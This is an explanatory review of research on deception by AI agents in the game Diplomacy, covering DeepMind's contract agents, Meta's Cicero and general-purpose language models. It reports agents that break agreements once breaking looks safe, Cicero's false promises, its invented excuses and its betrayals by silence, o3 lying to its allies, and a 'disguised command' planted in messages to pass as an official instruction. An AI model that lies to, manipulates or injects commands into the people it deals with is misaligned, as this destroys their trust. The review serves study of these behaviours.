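A second difficulty is that a model's false statement may be part of a role-play. MASK, a test of honesty in language models, includes a prompt in which the model is a secret agent whom the US president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also described its posture and steady gaze, as if it were writing a story. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect such prompts in real use, and most judged the MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from actual users. The question itself may have made the models more likely to call a prompt implausible. Still, a model that is writing fiction may not be trying to make anyone believe what it says, so a detector might be right not to flag the reply.

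Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another developer. The model kept to this identity under ordinary questioning. With the MASK prompts, by contrast, it almost always identified itself as Gemini when simply asked to stop role-playing. Smith and colleagues conclude that the first prompt may have changed what the model believed about itself, in which case its answer was false but not a lie. An agent in a long Diplomacy game could likewise repeat something false because another player's messages had convinced it.

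Smith and colleagues think that actions which contradict a speaker's words are the most convincing evidence of deceptive intent. Diplomacy is a better place to look for deception than a chat because a model must submit orders as well as talk. But inferring an agent's beliefs from its actions requires knowing what it wants and assuming that it acts sensibly to get it. If an agent breaks a promise by sending a fleet to Brest, it may want to win and never have meant the promise, or it may have meant the promise but misread the map.

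## How did agents built for Diplomacy handle broken agreements?

In experiments by Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind, agents that broke agreements won two to three times as often as agents that kept them. Most of this advantage disappeared when the other players punished violations. These agents exchanged exact contracts, whereas Meta's Cicero, also presented in 2022, negotiated with people in ordinary language. Meta's researchers tied each message to Cicero's plan at the time, but the plan could change after the next message, and critics found exchanges that look like deliberate betrayal.

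### Contracts instead of conversation

Kramár and colleagues began with programs that already played no-press Diplomacy. They call these programs agents, though they are not language models. Each has a policy network, which gives the probability that a player will choose a given set of orders, and a value network, which estimates each player's chance of winning from a given position. The networks learned from human games, then improved through trial and error. The researchers left the networks unchanged and added a procedure for making agreements.

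An agreement is a contract that restricts what two players may order on the next turn. Under the Mutual Proposal procedure, the only possible contract is peace, which holds for the turn if each player proposes it to the other. Under peace, neither player may move into a province the other occupies, enter or stay in a supply centre the other owns, or help another unit do so.

Under the Propose-Choose procedure, a contract lists the order for every unit on both sides. Each agent may propose one contract to each of the other players, then picks a single contract from those it has proposed or received. A contract takes effect only if both sides pick it, so an offer that mainly benefits the proposer is likely to fail.

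To evaluate a contract, an agent simulates the next turn many times, both with and without the contract. In each simulation, it samples orders for all seven players from the policy network, works out the resulting position and uses the value network to estimate the chances of winning. It then averages these estimates. If the policy network gives a unit a 50% chance of attacking, 30% of holding and 20% of moving elsewhere, a contract that forbids the attack raises the other two chances to 60% and 40%. Under Mutual Proposal, an agent proposes peace if its own average chance of winning is higher with the contract.

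Propose-Choose allows far too many contracts to check them all. An agent therefore samples promising orders for both sides, combines them into possible contracts and scores each one using the Nash bargaining solution, a rule from game theory. If *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the players' chances of winning under a contract, and *d*₁⁰ and *d*₂⁰ are their chances without it, the best contract maximises

(*d*₁ − *d*₁⁰)⁺ × (*d*₂ − *d*₂⁰)⁺,

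where ⁺ means that a negative number counts as zero. A contract therefore scores nothing if it leaves either player worse off.

For example, suppose England has a 20% chance of winning without a contract and France has a 10% chance. They could agree on one of three contracts. The last two columns show their gains in percentage points multiplied together.

| Contract | England's chance | France's chance | Score | Score if France could get 15% elsewhere |
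|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32% | 12% | 12 × 2 = 24 | 0 |
| B | 26% | 16% | 6 × 6 = 36 | 6 × 1 = 6 |
| C | 22% | 19% | 2 × 9 = 18 | 2 × 4 = 8 |

Contract A adds the most to the players' combined chances, but nearly all of the gain goes to England, so B scores higher. If France could raise its chance to 15% through a deal with Germany, it would gain little from B, and C would score highest. The agents estimate these alternatives before proposing anything, by simulating deals that other pairs of players might make.

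### What breaking a contract gained

Kramár and colleagues first tested negotiation with contracts that agents could not break. They mixed negotiating agents with silent ones in every proportion and compared win rates over 10,000 games. The negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as the silent agents under Propose-Choose, and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal. Both kinds of agent used the same networks, so the difference came from the agreements.

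The researchers then replaced some of the negotiators with deviators, which can break a contract after agreeing to it. A simple deviator chooses its orders as if it had never made the contract. A conditional deviator checks whether it would gain by breaking the contract.

In the earlier English Channel example, the contract has France attack Belgium with England's support. If England is a conditional deviator, it samples many possible orders, including ones the contract forbids, and simulates the turn assuming France will attack as agreed. It then compares the best order overall with the best order the contract allows. If moving to Brest gives England a better chance of winning than the best allowed order, England breaks the contract.

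Both kinds of deviator negotiate just as an honest agent does and only afterwards consider other orders. They never propose a contract in order to leave the other side exposed. An agent that looked for such contracts might gain even more, so these results may understate what planned deception could achieve against trusting agents.

### Breaking off talks and punishing

One defence is for the agent to stop negotiating with a player who has broken a contract. It does this for the rest of the game but otherwise plays as before.

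The other defence is to punish. A sanctioning agent normally chooses the orders that give it the best chance of winning, *V*ᵢ. If player *j* breaks a contract with it, the agent instead maximises

*V*ᵢ − α*V*ⱼ.

Kramár and colleagues set α to 1, so lowering the violator's chance of winning by one percentage point counts as much as raising the agent's own by one. Suppose one set of orders gives the agent a 20% chance and the violator 30%, while another gives them 18% and 22%. The first scores −10 and the second −4, so the agent chooses the second, accepting a two-point drop in its own chance to lower the violator's by eight.

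Responders who refuse low offers in the ultimatum game also accept a loss to punish the other player. A purely self-interested player would have no reason to carry out such a threat, but the researchers built the punishment into the Diplomacy agents, so players who break agreements can expect it.

The table compares win rates for the main pairings. A ratio above 1 means that the agents named first won more often.

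| Pairing | Ratio of win rates |
|---|---|
| Negotiators and silent agents | up to 2.49 (Propose-Choose) or 1.56 (Mutual Proposal) |
| Simple deviators and negotiators | clearly above 1 |
| Conditional deviators and negotiators | about 2 to 3 |
| Conditional deviators and agents that break off talks | much closer to 1, and below it in some mixes |
| Conditional deviators and sanctioning agents | below 1 when sanctioning agents are the majority |

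Sanctioning worked better than breaking off talks, although only the victim of a breach punished it, and agents did not remember the breach in the next game. But conditional deviators are easy to defend against this way, because they break a contract as soon as they see the slightest gain, which provokes punishment early in the game.

### Deviators that wait

Kramár and colleagues built a learned deviator, an agent that keeps every contract until breaking one looks both advantageous and safe. To judge this, it calculates how much the breach would immediately raise its chance of winning and how well the other players could retaliate.

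The measure of retaliation is the smaller of the strongest contract partner's chance of winning and the combined chance of all the players outside the contract. If either is low, the deviator has little to lose by provoking its partner. A partner with a low chance of winning is too weak to do much harm. If the outsiders' chance is low, the partner is the deviator's only serious rival and would try to stop it anyway.

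The researchers tried different thresholds for the two measures and, for each combination, ran more than 40,000 games with a learned deviator against six sanctioning agents. The best deviator won 1.7% more often than a sanctioning agent under Mutual Proposal and 1.0% more often under Propose-Choose. If every game had one winner, a 1.7% lead would mean that the deviator won about 14.5% of games and each opponent won 14.3%. With about 40,000 games, the margin of error on the ratio would be roughly 3%, so chance could explain the lead.

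The learned deviator honoured 99.8% of its contracts under Mutual Proposal and 99.7% under Propose-Choose. Under Mutual Proposal, it broke contracts on turn 82 on average, in games that averaged 101 turns. It won 53.1% of the games in which it broke a contract, but the breaches did not necessarily cause the wins, because the program had waited for a favourable position. Human players also often keep their promises until a decisive betrayal late in the game. Kramár and colleagues suggest that the design of Diplomacy rewards this behaviour.

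Punishment may be hard to sustain because it puts the punishing agent at a disadvantage, especially when many players break contracts. Agents that could change their behaviour might therefore stop punishing or start breaking contracts themselves. The researchers found that a population of punishing agents was nearly but not completely stable. To address this, they suggest having the same agents play one another repeatedly, or giving players reputations that last from game to game.

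The defences also require agents to know when a player has broken an agreement. They can tell here because the contract specifies which orders it allows and everyone sees the orders players give. Violations are harder to identify when players make agreements in conversation, because they can disagree about what someone promised and a violator can offer an excuse.

### Tying Cicero's messages to its plans

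Cicero combines a language model, which writes messages, with a planner, which chooses moves. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how "intents" connect the two. An intent is a set of planned moves for Cicero and the player it is writing to. The language model receives the intent along with the conversation and the state of the board. If the intent is for Cicero to move into Bulgaria with Italy's help, the model might write a message asking Italy for support.

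To train the model, the researchers needed an intent for every message in 40,408 human games. The moves a player went on to make could differ from the intent a message expressed, because the player might have been lying or might have changed plans later. The researchers therefore trained another model to predict moves from conversations, using only cases where an automatic lie detector found no deception about moves. This model labelled each message with the moves that the conversation implied at that point. In a small test, 97% of the labels matched the message, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

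During play, the planner supplied the intent. For Cicero, it used the move that Cicero currently planned to make that turn. For the other player, it chose the plausible move that was best for Cicero. Experts read messages for 126 situations and judged 93% of the messages consistent with the plan, compared with 83% when the language model didn't receive an intent.

Cicero also filtered its messages before sending them. One filter looked for messages that contradicted the intent and caught 65% of them in a test. Another rejected messages that would make the planned move less successful, such as a warning to the player Cicero was about to attack.

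This design made Cicero more honest about its current plan, but it had two large gaps. The planner recalculated the intent after every message Cicero sent or received, and Cicero played the last version, so a message could be accurate when sent but wrong a moment later. The intent's moves for future turns came from a model that imitated human players, not from the planner, so Cicero's promises about next year had little connection to what it would do then.

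Cicero did give some weight to its conversations when choosing its final orders, but not much. It chose the orders *a* that maximised

*u*(*a*) + λ log τ(*a*),

where *u* is the expected reward, τ is the probability that a human player would give those orders after the same conversation, and λ is 0.003. Suppose the conversation makes it 90% likely that a human would keep a promise and 1% likely that they would break it in a particular way. Breaking it then costs Cicero 0.003 × ln(90), or about 0.0135. If a win is worth 1, quite a small advantage would be enough to outweigh this.

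### Allowing for other players' lies

Cicero did not try to label other players' messages as true or false. It predicted what they would do by combining what people usually do after such a conversation with what would benefit the player. In one step of the calculation, the probability of an order is proportional to

τ(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ),

where *Q* is the order's value to the player. Here λ was larger than in Cicero's own choice of orders, so the conversation counted for more.

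In an invented example, England has promised to support France. Based on the conversation, the estimated chance is 90% that England will keep its promise and 10% that it will attack France. Attacking would gain England 0.1, and λ is 0.05. The weights are 0.9 for support and 0.1 × e² = 0.74 for an attack, so the predicted chance of an attack rises from 10% to 45%.

Bakhtin and colleagues show how Cicero's plans changed with another player's reply. Cicero, playing France, had proposed to England that they stop fighting. If England agreed to withdraw from the Channel in return for a French fleet backing off, Cicero estimated an 85% chance that England would do so and planned to withdraw its own fleet. If England replied that it couldn't trust France, Cicero put the chance of an English attack at about 90%, so it attacked Edinburgh with its fleet and left its armies on the coast to defend. If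 England asked France to move its armies out of Kiel and Holland, Cicero planned to withdraw the fleet but leave the armies in place, because moving them would have left it too vulnerable.

The sanctioning agents trusted every partner until that partner first broke a contract. Even before anyone had betrayed it, Cicero could reject a dangerous proposal. To do so, its planner had to judge the position and the other player's incentives correctly, but it did not have to detect a lie.

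### Forty games against people

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn, and sent 5,277 messages. It scored 25.8% on average, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

Meta did not explicitly tell the other players they were facing an AI in these games. Only one player mentioned suspecting this, in a chat after a game. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero sometimes contradicted its plans or sent messages that didn't fit the game, and think the short negotiation periods helped it avoid detection.

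They also write that Cicero was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". The score is not evidence for or against this claim, because a player can do well in Diplomacy either by cooperating or by betraying others at the right moment.

### The charge of deception

*AI Deception* argues that the transcripts contradict Meta's claim. The survey defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. This definition does not require a program to have beliefs or intentions of its own.

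In the strongest example, Cicero played France and planned with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would help defend the area against any invader. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. The survey calls this premeditated deception.

In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone, then quickly proposed to Germany that they attack England. Cicero finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. In another game, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to betray it.

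The survey also includes a lie that had nothing to do with moves. A technical fault took Cicero offline for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

Meta argued that Cicero sometimes changed its mind but never intentionally betrayed an ally. This could explain the demilitarised zone and the attack on Russia. Cicero may have planned to keep both agreements when it made them, then found a better move, in which case it broke its promises but did not lie.

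The North Sea example is harder to explain this way. *AI Deception* argues that Cicero cannot simply have changed its mind, because it had already planned the attack with Germany when it made its promise to England. *we need to talk about cicero*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that Cicero could technically have planned to attack while writing to Germany, switched to defending England while writing to England, and then switched back. The essay rejects this reading as absurd and argues that the effect on the other player matters more than what happened inside the program.

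Such a convenient change of plan would not be believable from a person. It is more plausible from Cicero, which recalculated its plan after every message, though the timing still looks suspicious. The message to England could also have contradicted Cicero's plan without anyone noticing. Experts judged about 7% of unfiltered messages inconsistent with the plan, and the filter missed about a third of contradictions. These rates suggest that three or four of the roughly 130 messages Cicero sent per game contradicted its plan.

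Such a message could have deceived another player even if the planner never chose deception. The language model might have written a false promise by mistake, and the filter for strategic value would not have rejected it if it helped the attack. A log of Cicero's intents for that turn would show whether Cicero changed its plan or sent a message that contradicted its plan.

Neither explanation covers the girlfriend story, because intents described only moves. The language model was probably imitating excuses people make in online games. The statement was false, but it is weak evidence of a strategy to deceive.

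### How often Cicero broke its promises

*AI Deception* describes "numerous examples" but doesn't estimate how common they were. Wongkamjan and colleagues report rates from 24 games between people and copies of Cicero. They also measured persuasion by recording each player's planned moves before negotiation. They counted a suggestion as successful if the player who received it adopted a move from it that they hadn't planned.

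| Sender and recipient | Messages containing a detected broken promise | Successful share of attempts to persuade |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.6% | 7.0% |

By this measure, Cicero broke promises to people about half as often as people broke promises to one another. The rates are rough because about half of the detector's flags were wrong, and it could not detect when a player broke an alliance or violated a demilitarised zone. Cicero may have been more honest than people about its immediate moves but still misled them about its longer-term loyalties.

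The people in these games, however, suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Unlike Cicero's opponents in the online league, they knew that some players were AI, and they got better at recognising them as the game went on.

People also lied more to Cicero than to each other. They marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies, and 45 of their messages to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues report these as 3.7% and 0.6% of all the messages that people sent. A fairer comparison divides each count by the number of messages sent to that kind of recipient, which gives 5.3% and 2.0%, still a large difference. The researchers suggest that people expected Cicero not to hold grudges, which would fit Kramár and colleagues' finding that breaking agreements is advantageous when nobody punishes it.

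### How much of its success came from talking

Copies of Cicero won 20 of the same 24 games. They played 99 of the 168 positions, so they would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally skilled. Cicero also averaged more supply centres than people did with every country. The gap was largest for Austria, where Cicero averaged 7.9 centres and people averaged 1.0.

Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games between copies of Cicero to test whether communication contributed to this strength. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The three communicating copies used full English, sent only messages about moves, or sent random messages from old games.

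The better of the two kinds of meaningful message added only 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. The researchers conclude that Cicero's strength comes mainly from its strategy. Cicero's estimates of positions were good enough that the researchers reused them in a lie detector a year later.

The experiment supports this conclusion for games between copies of Cicero, but is weaker evidence about games with people. Human players might refuse to cooperate with someone who sends random messages, or attack them for it. Kramár and colleagues' agents gained much more from communicating, but they agreed on exact orders and then carried them out.

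Jonathan May, one of Wongkamjan's co-authors, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous" and doesn't react much to what other players say. Humans' low success rate in persuading Cicero supports the second point. This may have protected Cicero from some lies, but would also have made it a less responsive ally.

### Silence, excuses and signals

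Counts of broken promises also leave out Cicero's silence when an honest message would have hurt it. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who helped develop Cicero, recalls that the agent generally did not lie about its plans but often stopped writing to a player it was about to betray.

Zijlstra explains that the language model would produce several honest messages about the planned move. The filter for strategic value would reject them all because they would warn the victim, so Cicero would send nothing. This is deception by omission if the victim was still relying on an earlier agreement.

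If Cicero's plans still involved cooperating with the player, it often opened the next round of negotiation with an excuse such as "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time" and added that it would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra thinks the language model learned the excuse from human players, who often use it after a silence. The player often accepted the excuse and went on cooperating, unless Cicero had used it before.

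These are one developer's recollections, and they don't include figures for how often any of this happened. But they fit the published design, which controlled what Cicero wrote about its moves but did not prevent it from giving false reasons for them afterwards.

Zijlstra also describes a betrayal in a no-press game, where players cannot exchange messages. He was playing Austria, and Diplodocus, another Meta program, was playing Italy. Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres, normally a hostile act, but then built two fleets and repeatedly ordered its units to support his. The support had no tactical use, so he took it as an offer to work together and left himself slightly exposed. Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. Zijlstra may have read an offer into moves that the program chose for other reasons, but he lowered his defences as he might have after a false promise.

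## What do general-purpose language models do in Diplomacy?

General-purpose language models can play complete games of full-press Diplomacy without being trained for it, but they often break their promises. Duffy and colleagues tracked the promises of four models and counted between 35% and 51% of them as broken. Some of these were probably mistakes or failures to act, and there is little evidence that models win because they lie.

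Cicero and the contract-making agents chose their moves with networks trained for Diplomacy. In the games described here, a single language model reads a description of the board, writes the messages and picks the orders. It has no filter like Cicero's to check its messages against its plans.

### Every's public games

In June 2025 the media company Every began streaming games in which seven language models at a time played the seven powers. Every's *AI Diplomacy* lists 18 models that took part. In each round of negotiation, a model could send up to five messages, privately or to everyone. Viewers could also see some of the reasoning behind its moves.

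OpenAI's o3 attracted the most attention. Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?* describes a game in which o3, playing Italy, told Germany that they were allies while working towards Germany's defeat. It told different players different stories for more than 40 game years. When Gemini 2.5 Pro looked likely to win as Germany, o3 led a coalition against it, secretly protected Gemini from elimination, and then won at the last moment.

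In a launch note on Product Hunt's *AI Diplomacy* page, the makers wrote that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused to betray anyone, even when it was losing. DeepSeek's R1 opened one game with an unprompted threat to burn another player's fleet, and its tone changed depending on which country it played.

Alex Duffy, who built the games, concluded that the models that lied and betrayed were the most successful. These stories show that some 2025 models could keep up a deception for a long time without being trained for the game. The stories are poor evidence of how often each model deceives or whether deception made it win, partly because Every chose them as highlights.

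Every also ran only "dozens" of games, which is too few to rank 18 models. If it ran 36 and divided the seven places in each game evenly among the models, each model would play 14 games, two as each country. If all the models were equally good and every game had a winner, each would win two games on average, but about two of the 18 would win four or more by luck and could look like much stronger players.

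The countries are not equally strong either, as the games between copies of Cicero showed, which makes it hard to judge a model from a single game. *Diplomacy Game Analysis* (2025), an automatically generated report on one of the project's games from May 2025, labels 84 of 228 moments as betrayals, 101 as collaborations and 43 as playing both sides. But each of the seven models played only one country, with o3 as Germany and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as Italy. That game alone therefore cannot show how much of o3's behavior came from its own habits, from the pressures on a country in the middle of the map, or from its reactions to those six opponents.

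A model that is peaceful in one game may be devious in another. In King's College London's *Shall we play a game?*, Kenneth Payne describes simulated nuclear crises he ran with three leading models. In scenarios without a deadline, Claude nearly always kept to its stated intentions while the stakes were low, which built trust. Once the conflict grew more serious, it regularly went further than it had signalled. Payne judged Claude the best of the three at building a reputation and then exploiting it.

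### One model against six weaker ones

Duffy and colleagues made the comparison fairer by giving every model the same country and opponents. The model under test always played France, and six copies of the 24-billion-parameter model Devstral-Small played the other powers. Each tested model played 20 games, with three rounds of negotiation per turn, and games without a winner stopped at the end of 1925.

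The harness gives the models much of the information they would otherwise have to work out from the map. For each unit, it lists the neighbouring provinces, the nearest enemy units, the nearest supply centres the player doesn't own, and the routes to them. It also lists every legal order. If a model takes more than 30 seconds or gives an invalid order, the software prompts the model again. If that fails, the software orders the unit to hold its position.

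A game can end for France in a win, survival to the final year or elimination. To cover all three outcomes with one number, Duffy and colleagues calculate

score = *Y*ₐ + *SC* + *W* (*Y*ₘ − *Y*_w),

where *Y*ₐ is the year in which the player was eliminated, or the last year allowed if it never was. *SC* is its number of supply centres at that point, *Y*ₘ is the last year allowed, and *Y*_w is the year of its win. *W* is 1 if the player won and 0 otherwise. The values below count years from 1900, which takes 1,900 off every score and doesn't affect comparisons.

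| What happens to France | Years | Centres | Bonus for an early win | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins in 1915 with 18 centres | 25 | 18 | 10 | 53 |
| Wins in 1925 with 18 centres | 25 | 18 | 0 | 43 |
| Survives to 1925 with 17 centres | 25 | 17 | 0 | 42 |
| Is eliminated in 1910 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A win in the final year scores only one point more than finishing with 17 centres, which is not a victory in Diplomacy. The score therefore mainly measures survival and growth, with a large reward for winning quickly. A model that waits for one decisive betrayal could win and still score less than a model that conquers its neighbours early.

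o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 scored highest, and the models with 24 billion parameters scored lowest. The confidence intervals overlap, so the broad order is more reliable than any model's exact place. Scores correlated at 0.65 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, so much of what the test measures is probably general ability rather than a special talent for negotiation.

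The ranking is also specific to games against weak opponents. Kimi-K2 communicated aggressively with weaker opponents but was more restrained with stronger ones. CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena* lists scores for 15 models, with Gemini 3 Pro first at 60%, o3 and Grok 4 Fast at 58%, and Claude Opus 4.5 at 57%. Kimi-K2 is ninth at 53%. The table doesn't give the opponents, the number of games or the scoring rule, so it is weak evidence of which model plays best, and it has no data on lying.

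### How much depends on the instructions

Changing the instructions can matter as much as changing the model. Under the original instructions, 58.9% of the orders from Mistral-Small, another small model, were for a unit to hold its position. Holding is sometimes right, but units have to move to take territory.

Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions three times to encourage attacks. The first version told the model to support its own attacks before those of its allies, which reduced holds to 45.8%. The second added that nearly every hold wastes a turn and that even a failed attack forces an enemy to defend, which reduced holds to 40.8%. The third said that players who hold never win and called the units "conquistadors, not castle guards", and holds fell to 24.1%.

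Playing as France, the same Devstral-Small model captured nearly twice as many centres with the third version, and won nine games out of ten instead of three. A difference in wins that large would be unlikely by chance, even with so few games (p = 0.02 by Fisher's exact test).

The ranking of models used the simpler instructions, because the researchers wanted to see how the models behave with little guidance. Other instructions might have produced a different order. Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* recommends GPT-5 to people with time to write a very good prompt and Claude 4 to people in a hurry. A model's apparent character may also depend on the instructions. A model that seems loyal under neutral instructions could become treacherous if the prompt calls its units conquistadors, and Duffy and colleagues don't report broken promises separately for each set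 of instructions.

### Counting broken promises

To measure reliability, the researchers studied eight games each by Kimi-K2, Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral-Small, all playing as France. One copy of GPT-4o read France's messages and picked out promises. If there were several, the software kept the one that GPT-4o identified with the most confidence. A second copy compared the promise with France's next orders and counted it as broken if France violated it directly or indirectly, or failed to act on it.

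On average, Gemini broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%. Combining the rates for each type of promise puts Qwen3 at about 44% and Mistral-Small at about 46%. The types differed much more than the models did:

| Share of promises broken | Defence (not attacking each other) | Neutrality (not interfering) | Offence (attacking together) | Support (helping a unit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
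| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign that the models understand how keeping a promise can put them at a strategic disadvantage. On their reading, the models keep promises that require little sacrifice and break those that would limit their freedom most.

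There is a simpler explanation. A program that ordered every unit to hold on every turn would keep all its promises of neutrality and break all its promises of support, without understanding any of them. Mistral-Small came close to doing this under the original instructions. The same pattern would appear if a model agreed to a joint attack and then forgot about it.

Mistakes could also add to the count of broken promises. The game rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid, far below the 66% to 76% of promised support orders that the judge counted as broken. But support orders were probably invalid more often than other orders, because they have to name the other unit and what it is doing. Duffy and colleagues list invalid support orders among the main problems in their first experiments. A model can also write a legal order that supports the wrong move.

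Promises not to attack are better evidence of a difference between models, because a player normally has to act to break one. Kimi-K2 broke 49.3% of its defence promises and 29.9% of its neutrality promises, while Gemini broke 18.9% and 10.4%. The two models were much closer on offence and support promises, which a player can break by doing nothing. Joint attacks made up 47.9% of Kimi-K2's promises and 25.2% of Gemini's, but this explains only a small part of the overall gap in broken promises. With Gemini's mix of promises, Kimi-K2 would still have broken about 48% of them.

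The models broke promises to their neighbours more often than promises to distant powers. Duffy and colleagues point out that neighbours are natural allies early on and rivals later. Neighbours are also within reach of a model's units, so a careless order is more likely to hurt them.

How reliable are the labels? Duffy and colleagues had GPT-4o label 50 messages at three temperatures. The labels agreed 84% of the time, but much of that agreement would happen by chance if most messages have the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

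κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

The reported kappa of 0.5 implies that *p*ₑ was about 0.68. The judge's agreement was therefore halfway between chance and perfect, which is usually called moderate. All three sets of labels came from the same model, so they could reflect the same misreading of the map. Measuring agreement with experienced human players would be a stronger test.

The overall figures are rough because there were only eight games per model and the judge was so inconsistent. They include honest mistakes as well as lies, because the judge compared messages only with orders. Checking the models' private diaries too would exclude some of those mistakes.

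These figures are also not comparable with the 0.8% that Wongkamjan and colleagues found for Cicero's messages to people, because their rate divides broken promises by all messages, most of which contain no promise. Their detector was also designed to find commitments to particular orders.

### Which messages change an opponent's mind?

Promises and lies are useful only if they affect other players. Duffy and colleagues tested whether they do by replaying one difficult moment many times, which takes about an eightieth of the tokens needed to play whole games. The moment is set in spring 1920, when every other power regards Turkey as an enemy and Turkey has one negotiation phase to improve those relationships.

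The researchers told Turkey which method to use: reason, a sincere apology, lying, an appeal to empathy, an appeal to fairness, or a disguised command. For the disguised command, Turkey's message included text made to look like an official instruction that the recipient had to obey. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1-mini took turns playing Turkey, with 20 trials for each method. Mistral-Small played all the other powers.

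An attempt succeeded if another power stopped rating Turkey as an enemy, even if the rating only moved one step to "unfriendly". Lying and apologising worked markedly better than reason, empathy or fairness, whose results were hard to distinguish from no effect. Lies succeeded 11% of the time and the disguised command 31%. The command also moved ratings more than twice as far as the next best method. Without the command, GPT-4.1-mini could barely change anyone's rating.

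A model that obeys the disguised command has mistaken an opponent's message for an instruction from someone in charge, which is a different error from misjudging an opponent by believing a false promise. A harness that clearly separates messages from instructions might prevent this error even if better judgement about Diplomacy does not.

The result for lying is evidence that deception can work better than honest argument against one small model in one desperate position. Turkey was assigned to lie, so the experiment doesn't show that any model would choose to lie there. It also measured the other powers' ratings of Turkey, not their orders, so a power that now calls Turkey "unfriendly" may still attack it.

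Apologies worked, and an apology doesn't have to contain anything false. Instructing a model to apologise sincerely doesn't guarantee that it will, and a player might apologise for an old attack while preparing another. But an honest apology may give a player in Turkey's position an alternative to lying that works about as well.

### What successful human players say

Games between people provide a much larger sample. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label messages from about 4,000 of these games for eight tactics: discussing moves, sharing information about other players, reasoning, building rapport, apologising, complimenting, reassuring, and giving personal thoughts.

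Players who used each tactic tended to gain more supply centres that year, but the correlations were weak. The correlation was highest for discussing moves (0.24), followed by rapport (0.20), and lowest for personal thoughts (0.13). Even discussing moves accounts for only about 6% of the variation in gains. Programs that used the tactics and message length to predict whether a player would gain centres were right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for always guessing the more common outcome.

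Eventual winners also used more of these tactics than losers, even when the researchers compared players with the same number of centres. That makes it less likely that winners used them more only because they were already ahead. But one of two players with the same number of centres may still have better-placed units, more willing allies or more enthusiasm for the game.

Apologies had a correlation of 0.18 with gaining centres, but the gains could easily have led to the apologies. The label covers regret about past moves, and a player who invades a neighbour in spring and keeps the conquest in the fall gains a centre and may apologise for the attack. Duffy and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem because they chose the method and then measured the response.

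Lying is not one of the eight tactics. "I'll support you into Belgium" counts as discussing a move whether or not the speaker means it. The study therefore suggests that detailed, friendly negotiation is associated with success among human players, but it doesn't show whether the honest or the dishonest part of that negotiation accounts for the success.

Li and colleagues then had three small language models, with 8 or 24 billion parameters, take over from people at 1,000 points in these games and write the next message. The models used the tactics differently from people and had particular trouble matching how people reassure others and share personal thoughts. The model furthest from human style was a version of Llama trained on the output of a reasoning model. Li and colleagues suggest that its focus on mathematics and programming had not prepared it for negotiation.

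Further training on 18,420 human messages, all from periods in which the player gained centres, brought the models closer to human style. The researchers didn't have the retrained models play, so the models may have learned to sound like successful players without playing any better. This matters if language models are to stand in for human Diplomacy players, because a message can mix rapport and reasoning as a human would and still propose a terrible move.

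### Does lying help, or do good players just lie more?

o3 had a larger lead over Kimi-K2 when Duffy and colleagues had both models play the benchmark again without messages (no-press games). Its average lead was 3.1 points in these games (p = 0.021). It had been 0.65 points in the games with messages, a lead that could easily be chance (p = 0.79). If o3 did well because it deceived the others, taking away its messages should have hurt it.

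o3's advantage over Kimi-K2 grew when neither could talk. The other powers had rated o3 surprisingly well for a player with such a large army, and Duffy and colleagues suggest that these good relationships made o3 less likely to take its allies' territory, which would mean that diplomacy hurt o3's results. Alternatively, Kimi-K2 may have gained more from talking than o3 did.

However, the change in the lead from 0.65 to 3.1 could well be noise, since a rough calculation from the reported p-values gives it a p-value of about 0.4. It is safer to conclude that o3 was strong enough tactically to beat Kimi-K2 without deceiving anyone, though its lies in Every's games may have added to that advantage.

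The promise counts don't show a simple link between deception and skill either. Kimi-K2 broke the most promises and was among the best players, but Mistral-Small, one of the weakest, broke more than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four models are too few to establish a correlation, and even a strong one would be ambiguous, because skill creates opportunities for betrayal. A growing power runs out of unowned centres and has to take them from other players, some of whom are its allies. As models gained centres, their relationships with the other powers worsened for all but Claude Opus 4. This fits Every's description of Claude as peaceful, though a model can have good relationships and still break promises.

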